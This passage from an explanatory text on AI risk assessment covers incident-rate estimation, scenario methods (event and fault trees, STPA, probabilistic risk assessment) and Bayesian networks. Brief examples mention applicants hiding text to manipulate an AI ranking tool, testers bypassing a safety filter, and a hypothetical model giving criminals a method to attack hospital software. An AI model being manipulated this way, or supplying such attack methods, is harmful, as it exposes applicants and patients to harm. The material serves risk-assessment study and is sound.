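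### Sorting incidents without exact rates

Rough estimates of exposure may still be enough to see which problems are growing. According to Santoro, who advises the project, the AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact are trying to sort types of incident into phases, from rare through rapidly expanding to endemic, by estimating factors such as the rate of harm and the scale of deployment for each type. For example, if reports of invented facts in medical notes tripled while the number of doctors using AI scribes grew tenfold, wider use could explain the increase without any decline in the product's quality.

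The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also looks for patterns over time, but it sorts 14 themes by their share of media coverage. A theme's share can fall while its harms increase, because journalists are writing more about other topics. The ranking is useful for choosing what to read next, but it can't be used to derive probabilities.

### How to get the missing numbers

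The cheapest remedy is a usage log in which the ranking company records every application its tool ranks, along with the software version, the employer and any correction by a recruiter. The company would then know its exposure exactly, and the version numbers would show where each count begins.

Regulators could make companies report these totals. Companies would have to report even for periods without incidents, because totals collected only after an incident would leave out all the companies that had none. Regulators should also choose the unit, or suppliers will choose units that make their incident rates look low. Many software suppliers already count uses for billing, so the extra work would often be small, although they may object to revealing their sales.

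A regulator shouldn't add voluntary reports to compulsory ones when calculating an incident rate, because people's willingness to report changes from year to year. Voluntary reports can still reveal hazards that no rule covers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries to discuss thresholds for compulsory reporting, voluntary channels and the reporting of near misses.

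The share of incidents that go unrecorded is the hardest number to get. One way to estimate it is to compare two independent lists. Suppose a database contains 60 wrongful rejections, a survey of applicants finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. The database contains 10 of the survey's 50 cases, or 20%, so the total is probably around 60 / 0.20 = 300. If striking cases are more likely to be on both lists, as they often are, the true total is higher. Without a second list, assessors may have to rely on expert judgement.

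A company can avoid much of this guesswork by looking for harms itself. Suppose the large employer rejects 5,000 applications from the group in a year. It draws 1,000 at random and asks experienced recruiters to reread them without seeing the ranking. If they find 40 people who deserved an interview, the estimate for the whole year is 200, with a range of about 140 to 260. At five minutes per application, this takes one person roughly two weeks. The recruiters may share the prejudices in the old hiring records, which would make the estimate too low. But the employer could also use the estimate to check a public database. If only one of those 200 people had ever appeared in it, the database would have recorded about one case in 200.

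## How does scenario analysis find risks that have not yet caused harm?

Counting and sampling can measure only harms that are already happening. To find other harms, people have to imagine how they could come about. The term "scenario analysis" covers two ways of doing this. *Exploratory scenarios* describe the futures that different combinations of a few driving forces would produce, such as how fast AI improves and how strictly governments regulate it. *Risk scenarios* trace one path from a hazard to a harm, such as from skewed hiring records to a rejection letter.

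The British Government Office for Science published five exploratory scenarios for 2030 in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023). The scenarios differ in how capable AI systems become, who controls access to them, how well safety measures work, how widely people use AI, and how much countries cooperate. In one scenario, companies automate so many jobs that the public turns against AI, and in another, AI falls short of expectations.

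The ranking company could use these futures to test its safeguards. For example, it relies on recruiters to catch the tool's mistakes, but there may be few recruiters left in the future with mass automation. The company couldn't copy any of the five futures into its risk file, though, because none of them includes a fault in the tool, a sequence of events that an engineer could interrupt, or a probability. The EU's Code of Practice therefore calls for risk scenarios.

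A team can use the *Futures Wheel* to trace how a general trend might lead to a specific harm. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes the method. The team writes a trend in the middle of a page, asks what would happen next, and puts the answers it finds plausible in a ring around the trend. It then asks the same question about each answer, until there are three rings. If the trend is "every large employer ranks applications by machine", the first ring might contain "applicants write for the machine", the second "advisers sell tricks for a high score", and the third "people who can't pay for advice stop getting interviews". A company could then work out step by step how its own tool might cause that last harm.

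### Event trees, fault trees and STPA

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) lists what a complete risk scenario contains: the event that starts it, the conditions it needs, the later events in causal order, the points where a safeguard may work or fail, and the final harm. The paper also reviews the methods that older industries use to build such scenarios.

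With an *event tree*, the analyst starts from a cause and works forwards, asking at each safeguard whether it works. Here is a small one for the ranking tool:

- The tool gives a qualified applicant a low score because of an employment gap. Does the recruiter read to the bottom of the list?
  - **Yes:** the applicant gets an interview.
  - **No:** does a second recruiter reread the low-ranked applications?
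    - **Yes:** the applicant gets an interview a few days late.
    - **No:** the applicant gets a rejection letter. Does the applicant ask for a review?
      - **Yes:** the employer corrects the mistake, if the job is still open.
      - **No:** the applicant loses the chance, and nobody learns of the fault.

The last outcome is the worst for later applicants too, because the fault stays in the tool. The tree also suggests a simple safeguard missing from the company's plans, which is to tell applicants in the rejection letter that they may ask for a review.

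With a *fault tree*, the analyst starts from the harm and works backwards to what could cause it, joining causes with AND if all of them must occur and with OR if any one is enough. For example, an employer wrongly rejects a qualified applicant if the tool ranks the application too low AND nobody reads it, OR if a filter rejects it automatically. The tool may rank it too low because it learned a pattern from skewed data, OR because the employer uses it for an unsuitable kind of job, OR because other applicants raised their own rankings by hiding text in their applications.

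The analyst then looks for *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the harm. This tree has four:

1. Skewed data and an unread application
2. An unsuitable job and an unread application
3. Hidden text and an unread application
4. An automatic filter

A failure of the filter is enough on its own to cause the harm, so the company should probably examine the filter first. The other three sets all include the unread application, so a good second reader would protect against all of them. Analysts often combine the two kinds of tree, using an event tree to lay out the sequence of events and a fault tree to find out why each safeguard might fail.

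Both trees are best at finding things that break, but people can come to harm when every part works as its designers intended. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is better suited to such cases. The analyst draws the people and machines as control loops, in which somebody or something gives an instruction and gets information back about the result. For each instruction, the analyst asks in which circumstances it would be unsafe. There are four standard prompts, applied here to a recruiter who sends rejection letters:

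| Prompt | Unsafe case |
|---|---|
| The instruction is missing | The recruiter never sends the letters, and applicants turn down other jobs while they wait |
| The instruction itself causes harm | The recruiter rejects people whose applications nobody has read |
| The timing or order is wrong | The letters go out before the second recruiter has finished |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The recruiter switches on automatic letters for one busy week, and they stay on for a year |

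Next, the analyst looks for the reasons. The recruiter's screen may show "ranking complete" but not how many applications a person has opened. Recruiters may also never learn what happened to the people they rejected, so they have no reason to distrust the ranking. No component has failed in either case, and an engineer who tested the tool by itself would find nothing wrong.

### Choosing which scenarios to study

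Each point where events can go two ways can double the number of paths, so ten such points can produce as many as 1,024 paths. Deliberate misuse adds more combinations. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, describe each misuse scenario by its actor, target and *vector*, or attack route. For cyber attacks, they combined a five-level scale of attackers, from hobbyists to the most capable states, with existing lists of critical industries and attack types, which produced 560 combinations.

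They decide which ones to keep by asking:

- **History:** Have attackers of this kind often done this?
- **Plausibility:** Would they try? Hobbyists rarely attack well-guarded military targets.
- **Capability:** Does the attack depend on skills that a language model could supply?
- **Throughput:** Could a model let the attacker do much more of it?
- **Novelty:** Does the model make an attack possible that was impossible before?

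Cybersecurity experts then check the selection, which for cyber attacks came to nine scenarios.

The first criterion is a little awkward for a method meant to find harms that have not happened yet, so Murray and colleagues include some novel elements to balance it. A regulator should also ask about the combinations that the company dropped. The total risk estimated from nine scenarios is useful for deciding whether to release a model if they represent most of the risk, but misleading if they represent a tenth of it, however carefully the company estimated each one. If the company gave a one-line reason for dropping each group of combinations, an outside expert could at least object.

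The company also has to decide how finely to divide each scenario. Small steps are easier for experts to estimate and show where a safeguard would help most. But Murray and colleagues point out that dividing a step can make the result worse. An expert who estimates whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything known about past break-ins. If the analyst replaces that question with five narrower ones about a particular method, the answers leave out every other way in. Different experts may also picture different methods, so their combined answers describe an attack that could not happen.

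### Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI

SaferAI studies a few scenarios in depth. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, instead aim for the widest possible coverage. They start from probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to calculate how likely different sequences of failures are to damage a reactor. An AI model has no pumps and valves with known failure rates, so they begin with four *aspects* of the system. For a model that finds flaws in software, these might be:

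- **Capabilities:** it can plan an attack in many steps.
- **Domain knowledge:** it knows how hospital software works.
- **Affordances:** it has internet access and can run programs.
- **Impact domains:** its actions can affect patients, companies and public services.

The assessors go through a taxonomy of these aspects and use several prompts to think of hazards. In *bottleneck analysis*, they imagine one aspect at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same. They also look for harm from both *competence*, as when the model finds a flaw for a criminal, and *incompetence*, as when it wrongly tells a hospital technician that a system is secure. A combination of the two can be worse than either alone, as when a model is excellent at planning but poor at noticing side effects. In more thorough versions of the method, assessors also examine pairs of aspects.

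For each serious hazard, they trace a pathway with six elements, working forwards from the model, backwards from the harm, or both:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The model knows how hospital software works |
| First hazard | It gives a criminal group a working method of attack |
| Intermediate steps | The group breaks into one hospital and locks its records |
| Propagation | Hundreds of hospitals run the same software, so the group repeats the attack |
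| Final hazard | Emergency departments can't see patients' records |
| Affected domain | People's health |

The fourth element is the main addition to an ordinary event tree. Wisakanto and colleagues list *propagation operators*, which are ways a harm can spread or grow in society. For example, small harms can accumulate, or many organisations can share one weakness. For the ranking tool, considering shared weaknesses could have led the company to identify the case of the applicant whom five employers reject because they all use the same software.

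The assessors then place each scenario in one of six severity bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and one of nine likelihood bands. They work out the likelihood step by step, for example as

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse).

Test results can support individual steps. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, this is partial evidence for the step in which a criminal does the same. A table converts the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

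The likelihood bands are very wide. The top one runs from odds of 1:1 to 1:10, the bottom one covers anything less likely than one in a trillion, and the seven in between each span a factor of nearly 40 on average. Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide bands to avoid false precision about events that have never happened. That is a fair reason, but a safeguard could make a harm ten times less likely and leave it in the same band.

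When several people assess a system, they first estimate separately, then discuss large differences and adopt the highest estimate that still seems well justified. The report card also gives the highest risk level in each group of aspects, because an average could obscure one terrible scenario among many mild ones. But a model with one scenario at level 6 gets the same rating as a model with thirty, so readers also need the second output, which counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood. The third output is a log of the evidence and assumptions for every scenario. It is probably the most useful of the three to a regulator, who can dispute a single step without rejecting the whole assessment.

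Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios "potentially overwhelming". Wisakanto and colleagues accept the loss of depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They offer shallower versions for companies with less time, and each report includes a code for the version used. When they described the method, it was an early spreadsheet in its first user tests. Expert reviewers liked how it breaks up complicated scenarios and asked for exercises to train assessors, but their approval doesn't show that assessors find more risks with it. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that assessors may stick too closely to the examples in the spreadsheet and miss stranger possibilities.

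### Experiments on foreseeing harms

All these methods depend on what the assessors can think of, and several research groups have built tools to help them. *RiskLens* (2026) describes an early one, AHA!, which uses language models to generate examples of how a system's failures could harm different people. The tool's developers interviewed nine professionals in responsible AI, who found harms they thought they would have missed. Some noted that the tool could leave users reviewing a long list of harms instead of inventing them.

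A later paper, *Farsight* (2024), tested whether a tool helps people find more harms. While people write instructions for a language model, the tool shows them reports of similar incidents and suggests possible victims and harms that they can edit. The 42 participants, recruited at Google, first listed the harms of an email summariser without help. They then practised on another product with Farsight, a written guide, or a simpler version of the tool called Farsight Lite. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help, so the comparison measured what they had learned.

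Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, wanted to reach practitioners who regard responsible AI ("RAI") as paperwork. They asked 29 people to look for harms in their own projects, first without help and then with either plain or vivid stories that a language model had written about such a project. In one vivid story, software that schedules lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and delays its repairs, so a disabled employee gets trapped for hours.

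In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) worked with six teams of three. In each team, a developer wrote plans for AI systems, and a designer and a product manager looked for harmful choices in those plans. The reviewers had an ordinary document with a harm guide, a checklist for each stage of development, or the checklist and a language model that simulated affected people. Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops with 54 people, some with AI help and some without.

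| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Farsight* | Change in the number of harms people listed without help | +2.42 after Farsight, +3.00 after Farsight Lite, −0.14 after the written guide |
| Nahar and colleagues | New categories of harm in the second task | 1.38 with vivid stories, 0.31 with plain ones |
| Wu and colleagues | Harmful choices found per reviewer | 1.9 with the document, 3.7 with the checklist, 5.6 with simulated people added |
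| Govers and colleagues | Quality of the assessment with and without AI | Better for a chatbot companion, limited improvement for a kidney-allocation system |

These aids clearly helped people list more harms, but it is less clear that they helped people find more important ones. In Wu and colleagues' study, raters considered the harms listed with extra help more likely but not more severe. Farsight changed neither the average likelihood rating nor the average severity rating. Raters in the Farsight study also agreed only slightly more than they would by chance, with agreement scores of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. If experts can't agree which harms are serious, it is hard to pick out the important ones from a longer list.

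Everyone in Nahar and colleagues' study worked without stories first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the change between the two tasks. Comparing vivid with plain stories avoids this problem, because both groups read their stories in the second task. But people with vivid stories spent twice as long on that task (16.6 minutes against 8.3), so some of the benefit may come from paying attention for longer.

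The kidney result suggests that language models help less with work that needs specialist knowledge, though newer models may well do better. Govers and colleagues also found that teams used AI less while collecting their first ideas than while grouping them and planning safeguards. The researchers recommend that AI offer only hints at the start, and only when people are stuck. The ranking company could follow this advice by having its staff write their own scenarios before seeing any from a model.

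Simulated victims are not a substitute for real ones. Two of Wu and colleagues' reviewers worried that the simulated people might be inaccurate, and the study did not test whether real people would have done better. The company could test this by asking a dozen rejected applicants to read its scenarios and say what is missing.

Counting predicted harms also measures foresight only indirectly. Wu and colleagues adapted their plans from real cases in the AI Incident Database, so a stricter test could count how many reviewers predicted the harm that actually happened.

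### The conjunction error

Vivid stories help people notice a harm, but they also make it seem likelier. Touzet and colleagues warn that people judge an event by how easily examples come to mind, so experts may give too much weight to a recent, dramatic failure. Added detail can have a similar effect. A story becomes more convincing as its parts fit together, but each added condition can only lower its probability:

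P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*, given *A*) ≤ P(*A*).

The *conjunction error* is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who named it, demonstrated it in 1983 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though relations break off in every future where both events happen.

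A scenario for the ranking tool could say only that the tool wrongly rejects a qualified applicant. A more detailed version could describe a nurse who took four years off to raise twins, applies to an understaffed hospital, and loses the job to someone less experienced. If the detailed version adds five details, and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, it is 0.8⁵, or about a third, as likely as the plain version, although many readers would find it more believable.

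Assessors can use vivid stories to search for risks, but before estimating a probability they should remove every detail that the harm doesn't need, leaving "a qualified applicant with an employment gap gets a rejection letter". Otherwise they may also underestimate the risk. Multiplying the probabilities of all the details in the nurse's story gives a tiny number that leaves out the accountants and drivers who could be harmed in the same way. Forty such stories that don't overlap, each with a 0.1% chance, have a combined chance of 4%.

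### When to stop looking

No method can prove that a list of scenarios is complete. A fault tree contains only the causes that somebody thought of, and Wisakanto and colleagues concede that their framework cannot fully address unknown risks. STPA lets an inspector check for completeness, but only against the company's diagram. If the diagram has 12 instructions, the four prompts produce 48 questions, and the inspector can check that each one has an answer. But if the company left out the outside agency that handles its customers' busiest vacancies, all 48 answers could be correct and the analysis would still miss the agency's mistakes.

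The company can roughly estimate how many scenarios it has missed by having two teams search separately and comparing their lists, as it could with two lists of incidents. If one team finds 20 scenarios, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. Together the teams have found 25, so they have missed about five, and probably more, because colleagues tend to overlook the same strange scenarios. If only three scenarios were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100, and the company would have good reason to keep looking.

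## How does a Bayesian network estimate a risk?

Fault trees and event trees show how a harm could come about, but the company still has to work out how likely the harm is. It can't just add up the probabilities of its scenarios, because the scenarios share events. In the fault tree for the ranking tool, for example, three of the four combinations included an application that nobody reads. A *Bayesian network* puts the events into one graph, from which the company can calculate the probability of any of them. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, presented the idea in *Bayesian Networks* (1985) and set out the mathematics in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (1986).

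### The graph and its tables

Each variable in the graph stands for something uncertain, such as whether the ranking is biased. Arrows run from direct causes to their effects, and a variable's direct causes are its *parents*. The arrows cannot form a loop. Every variable has a *conditional probability table*, which gives its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values.

Here is a small network for the ranking tool. Its numbers are invented and separate from those in the earlier table of three scenarios.

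| Variable | Parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| S: the training data are skewed | None | 0.3 |
| B: the ranking is biased | S | 0.6 if S, otherwise 0.1 |
| T: a bias test flags the tool | B | 0.8 if B, otherwise 0.1 |
| O: human review is effective | None | 0.5 |
| H: large-scale wrongful rejection | B and O | 0.2 if B and O; 0.7 if B without O; 0.02 if not B |

The graph is S → B → H ← O, with another arrow from B to T. H means that a large employer wrongly rejects hundreds of qualified applicants within a year. The 0.02 covers other causes, such as the employer's own age limit.

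The missing arrows are assumptions too. There is no arrow from S to H, because skewed data can harm applicants only by making the ranking biased. Once the company knows whether the ranking is biased, learning more about the data doesn't change the probability of harm. If a variable's parents always shield it from earlier variables in this way, the *joint probability*, meaning the probability of one complete set of values, is the product of each variable's probability given its parents:

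P(*x₁*, …, *xₙ*) = ∏ P(*xᵢ* | parents of *xᵢ*).

For the ranking tool, this gives

P(S, B, T, O, H) = P(S) × P(B | S) × P(T | B) × P(O) × P(H | B, O).

For example, suppose the data are skewed, the ranking is biased, the test misses the bias, the review is ineffective, and the harm occurs. The probability of all this is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.0126, or about 1.3%.

Without the graph, the company would have to estimate a probability for each of the 32 possible combinations of five yes-or-no variables. The network needs only ten numbers. Twenty variables would have more than a million combinations. Pearl argued that a network also suits the way people think, because they can judge how likely an effect is given its direct causes but find it hard to judge a long list of events together. Separate judgements about overlapping pairs of events can also contradict one another, whereas the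 probabilities in a network's tables are always consistent with one another.

### From the tables to a probability of harm

The company starts with the ranking. It is biased with probability

P(B) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25.

If it is biased, the harm depends on the review, which works half the time. The probability of harm is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45. Combining the cases with and without bias gives

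P(H) = 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.1275.

Now the company runs the bias test, and it flags the tool. A flag can be correct (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20) or a false alarm (0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075), so

P(B | flag) = 0.20 / 0.275 = 0.727

P(H | flag) = 0.727 × 0.45 + 0.273 × 0.02 = 0.333.

If the test finds nothing, the same steps give

P(B | clean) = 0.05 / 0.725 = 0.069

P(H | clean) = 0.069 × 0.45 + 0.931 × 0.02 = 0.050.

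The test therefore moves the estimate from about one in eight to either one in three or one in twenty. A clean result still leaves some risk, because the test misses one biased tool in five and the harm can have other causes. Even a perfect test couldn't bring the estimate below 0.02.

### What a network adds to a risk matrix

Many organisations use a *risk matrix* instead, a grid with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend matrices to AI developers for comparing risks and setting priorities. The ranking company might put large-scale wrongful rejection in a cell for "serious" harms with a likelihood of 10–50%. After a flag, the probability rises from 13% to 33%, but the risk stays in the same cell. A matrix also has no rule for how far new evidence should move a risk. The network does, but it gives only the probability of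 the harm, so the company still has to estimate the severity.

A network also works backwards. Suppose the harm has occurred at one employer and nobody has run the bias test:

| Possible cause | Probability before the harm | Probability after the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed training data | 30% | 65% |
| Biased ranking | 25% | 88% |
| Ineffective review | 50% | 75% |

Investigators should probably start with the ranking. If they then discover that the review was effective, the probability that the ranking was biased falls from 88% to 77%, because an effective review would usually have prevented a biased ranking from causing harm. Before the harm occurred, learning about the review would not have changed the probability that the ranking was biased.

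The company can compare safeguards by changing one part of the network and recalculating:

| Change | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 12.8% |
| The training data are never skewed | 6.3% |
| The review is always effective | 6.5% |
| Both | 3.8% |

Clean data and effective review are almost equally good, so the choice depends mainly on what they cost. (Influence diagrams, the subject of the next section, include such costs.)

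### Seeing and doing

These comparisons are valid only if the arrows run from cause to effect. In a later encyclopedia entry, also called *Bayesian Networks* (2011), Pearl uses a garden sprinkler to explain the difference between seeing and doing. Somebody who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, but somebody who turns it on learns nothing about the season. To calculate the effect of an action, an analyst therefore deletes the arrows into the variable that the action changes and fixes its value.

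The bias test works the same way. Seeing a clean result lowers the probability of harm to 5%. But if engineers adjust the tool until it passes this test, without removing the bias, they have set the result themselves, and the probability of harm is still 12.8%. A regulator who receives a clean result should ask whether the engineers had seen the test applications beforehand.

Mistaking correlation for causation can lead engineers to adopt a safety measure that increases risk. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with invented figures for a car's camera system. The system misses 4.8% of brightly lit objects and 5.3% of moderately lit ones. The rate is lower for bright objects because they appear mostly in sunshine, when the system works better anyway. In any given weather, it misses a larger share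 of brightly lit objects than of moderately lit ones. An engineer who relied on the first two figures might brighten every picture, which would raise the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. Shifting the pictures towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose two recruiters reread the low-ranked applications, and each overlooks 10% of the qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook the same applicant in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases.

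But suppose that in 5% of cases the file they both receive lacks a page, so neither can see that the applicant is qualified. Each recruiter still overlooks 10% overall, which means that each overlooks about 5.3% of the applicants whose files are complete. The probability that both fail is now

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² = 0.053.

This *common-cause failure* makes a double mistake more than five times as likely as the company thought. Adding a third recruiter would hardly help. Three independent recruiters would overlook only 0.1% of qualified applicants, but with the missing pages, all three would still overlook 5.0%.

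Pieces of evidence can also share a cause. If the company runs its bias test three times, gets three clean results and treats them as independent, the estimated probability of a biased ranking falls to 0.4%. But if all three runs use the same applications, the second and third may add no information, in which case the probability is still 6.9%, as it was after the first.

Standard fault-tree calculations assume that the basic causes are independent. In a Bayesian network, the analyst can add a cause that affects two safeguards as a parent of both. Gansch and colleagues do this for a car with two sensors. Dense traffic directly impairs the second sensor and also blocks the view of the first. A fault tree with independent causes would leave out the effect on the first sensor.

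### BMW's traffic-jam system

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW used such methods to develop its Personal Pilot L3 and get it approved. The system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The published numbers illustrate the method but don't measure the real car's risk.

A simple example shows why the designers wanted a network. Three sensors (a camera, a radar and a laser scanner) watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's probability of a miss as

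(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2),

so a sensor with a clean record gets about 0.1% and not zero. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail together is about 0.000011, or one in 91,000. Testers who treated the car as a sealed box would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate.

Most of that saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues warn that radar and laser scanners can both have trouble telling stationary objects from the background. Suppose this shared weakness made both sensors miss a pedestrian in one of every 10,000 encounters. The car would then fail to brake about ten times as often as estimated, but a test of 1,000 encounters would have about a 90% chance of including no double miss. A test of that size therefore can't establish independence. The designers have to rely partly on engineering arguments,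 for example that the sensors are of different kinds and that their software was trained on separate data. They also have to add the remaining shared causes to the graph.

The full network covers one hazard at a time. For a vehicle that sticks out into the car's lane, it looks roughly like this:

| Part of the network | Variables | Main source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | The car's speed; the other vehicle's type, position and angle | Cars that customers already drive |
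| Sensors | The distance at which each sensor detects the vehicle | Test-track runs with the new sensors |
| Collision | Speed at impact | A calculation from speed, detection and braking |
| Injury | Severe injury or death | Accident statistics |

The car's speed is a common cause because it affects the braking distance and the detection distance of all three sensors. Most of these variables are quantities. *Survey of Bayesian Networks Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes an earlier risk network for autonomous vehicles in which every variable was yes-or-no. Yes-or-no variables would be too crude here, because a sensor that detects the vehicle late may still let the car slow down enough to prevent a serious injury.

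A computer estimates the risk by simulation. It draws a value for each variable, starting with those that have no parents, and then calculates the chance of a severe injury or death. Over 100,000 repetitions, that chance averaged 0.0056% per encounter. With one encounter every 50 hours, that makes 1.12 cases per million hours of driving. The rate for human drivers in the example is 0.15, and BMW's target was a lower rate than that for all hazards combined, so this hazard alone exceeded the limit more than sevenfold.

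The designers then looked for the variables with the greatest influence. The car's speed mattered most, while more precise control of the car would hardly have helped. They limited how much faster the car may go than the traffic in the neighbouring lanes, because congestion in those lanes made vehicles pull out. They decided against a lower top speed because drivers could then seldom have used the system.

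Werling and colleagues give a margin of error of about 20% for the simulated risk. This margin covers only the randomness of the simulation, so a wrong arrow or a badly estimated table could cause a much larger error. The network also leaves out ordinary software bugs. BMW dealt with these by following the development rules in industry standards, because there is no widely accepted way to estimate their probability.

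The method calls for validating the model with data the developers haven't used, comparisons between the simulation and the actual vehicle, and monitoring after the sale. In one example, a team examines every emergency stop by customers' cars and shuts the system down on stretches of road where incidents cluster. Werling and colleagues state that the system is operating within expectations, but they publish neither the predicted nor the observed injury rate. Their paper is good evidence that a company can use a network to find and fix a weakness before release, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the final estimate was accurate.

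Other researchers have fitted networks to crash records. In *A comparative study of collision types between automated and conventional vehicles*, Novat, Kidando and colleagues (2023) used 127 crashes of automated cars and 865 of conventional ones in California. They found that automated cars were 43% more likely to be in rear-end crashes. But their data include only crashes, so the network can describe which kinds of crash happen but can't estimate how often a car crashes per mile. Crash records are better suited to choosing test scenarios, as *Intersection Two-Vehicle Crash Scenario Specification for Automated Vehicle Safety Evaluation* (2022) does with about 150,000 American records.

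### When the tables get too large

The table for H needs four rows, one for each combination of B and O. Each additional yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows, so a variable with ten parents needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the company had 1,000 test cases, many of these rows would have no data at all, and few specialists would patiently estimate a thousand probabilities. (How to get reliable estimates from specialists is the subject of a later section.)

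One remedy is to group the causes. If the ten parents fall into two groups of five, and each group acts through one intermediate variable, the tables need only 32 + 32 + 4 = 68 rows.

Another shortcut is the *noisy-OR*, which Pearl described as a common pattern in people's causal thinking. It applies when each cause could produce the effect by itself, but doesn't always do so. The analyst estimates one probability *pᵢ* for each cause, and the probability of the effect is

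P(effect) = 1 − ∏ (1 − *pᵢ*),

where the product covers only the causes that are present. Suppose an employment gap leads to a low score with probability 0.3, an unusual file format with 0.2, and an unfamiliar job title with 0.1. An application with all three gets a low score with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.496. Ten causes need ten numbers instead of 1,024, plus one more if the effect can also occur without any of them.

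The noisy-OR assumes that the causes neither block nor strengthen one another. If the tool ignored short employment gaps unless the job title was also unfamiliar, the formula would give a wrong answer for such applications. The formula also can't represent the human review in the ranking network, because an effective review prevents harm.

Large networks can also take too long to calculate. According to Pearl's encyclopedia entry, exact calculation is *NP-hard* in general, which in practice means that the time needed can grow very quickly as networks become larger and more connected. In such cases, analysts use simulation instead, as BMW's designers did.

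### Which numbers matter most

The company probably isn't sure of any of its ten numbers. In a *sensitivity analysis*, it varies them within plausible limits and sees how much the result changes:

| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed data | 0.3 | 0.1–0.5 | 8–17% |
| Biased ranking if the data are skewed | 0.6 | 0.4–0.8 | 10–15% |
| Effective review | 0.5 | 0.3–0.7 | 10–15% |
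| Harm without a biased ranking | 0.02 | 0.01–0.05 | 12–15% |

The company should check its training data first, since uncertainty about the data affects the risk estimate most. This order depends on the range the company gives each input, so it could avoid examining an input by giving it a narrow range. A regulator should therefore ask for the reasons behind the ranges as well as for the estimates.

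The table omits the bias test's accuracy because accuracy doesn't affect the estimate until someone runs the test. A flag then raises the probability of harm to 38% if the false-alarm rate is 5%, but only to 27% if the rate is 20%.

Varying one number at a time also understates the total uncertainty. The probability of harm ranges from 5% when all four inputs in the table are at their most favourable values to 28% when all are at their least favourable.

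Changing one factor at a time can also hide an influence completely. Werling and colleagues showed this with simulated tests of a sensor. In 100 runs done this way, the angle of the other vehicle seemed not to matter, because the runs changed the angle only at low speed, where it had no effect. They then did 96 runs that covered every combination of the factors, and the angle had a large effect at high speed.

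### Missing variables

Sensitivity analysis cannot reveal a variable that is missing from the graph. In the ranking network, biased rankings and ineffective reviews are independent, but a shortage of recruiters could cause both. An understaffed employer may have made hurried, prejudiced decisions that ended up in the training data, and may now have no time to check the rankings.

Suppose the review is effective in only 20% of cases with a biased ranking, and in 60% of the others. Overall, it is still effective half the time (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5), as in the original table. But the probability of harm rises from 12.8% to

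0.25 × (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7) + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.165.

An auditor who separately checked how often rankings are biased and how often reviews work would find both figures correct but miss the error.

Touzet and colleagues describe the graph itself as a strong assumption that is hard to validate fully, but they also think networks make a company's assumptions easier to audit. Both points seem right. An auditor who knows how employers work can look at the graph, notice that nothing connects S with O, and ask why. The auditor couldn't see that assumption in a single number or a cell in a matrix.

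### Feedback loops and adaptive attackers

The rule against loops is a problem for AI systems that learn from their own effects. If the company retrains its tool every year on its customers' latest hiring decisions, a biased ranking this year leads to skewed data next year, which makes the next ranking more likely to be biased. Showing this effect with an arrow from B back to S would create a loop.

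The usual solution is to give each year its own copy of the variables, so that this year's ranking is a parent of next year's data. Suppose next year's data are skewed with probability 0.9 after a biased ranking and 0.3 otherwise. The probability of harm then rises from 12.8% in the first year to 16.0% in the second and 16.9% in the third, before levelling off at about 17.4%. A single-year network would not show this increase.

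Copying the variables works for a loop that analysts understand and can divide into steps, but it is much harder for effects that spread through a whole society. Murray and colleagues, whose risk models also trace harm step by step, do not claim that their method covers diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as labour market disruption.

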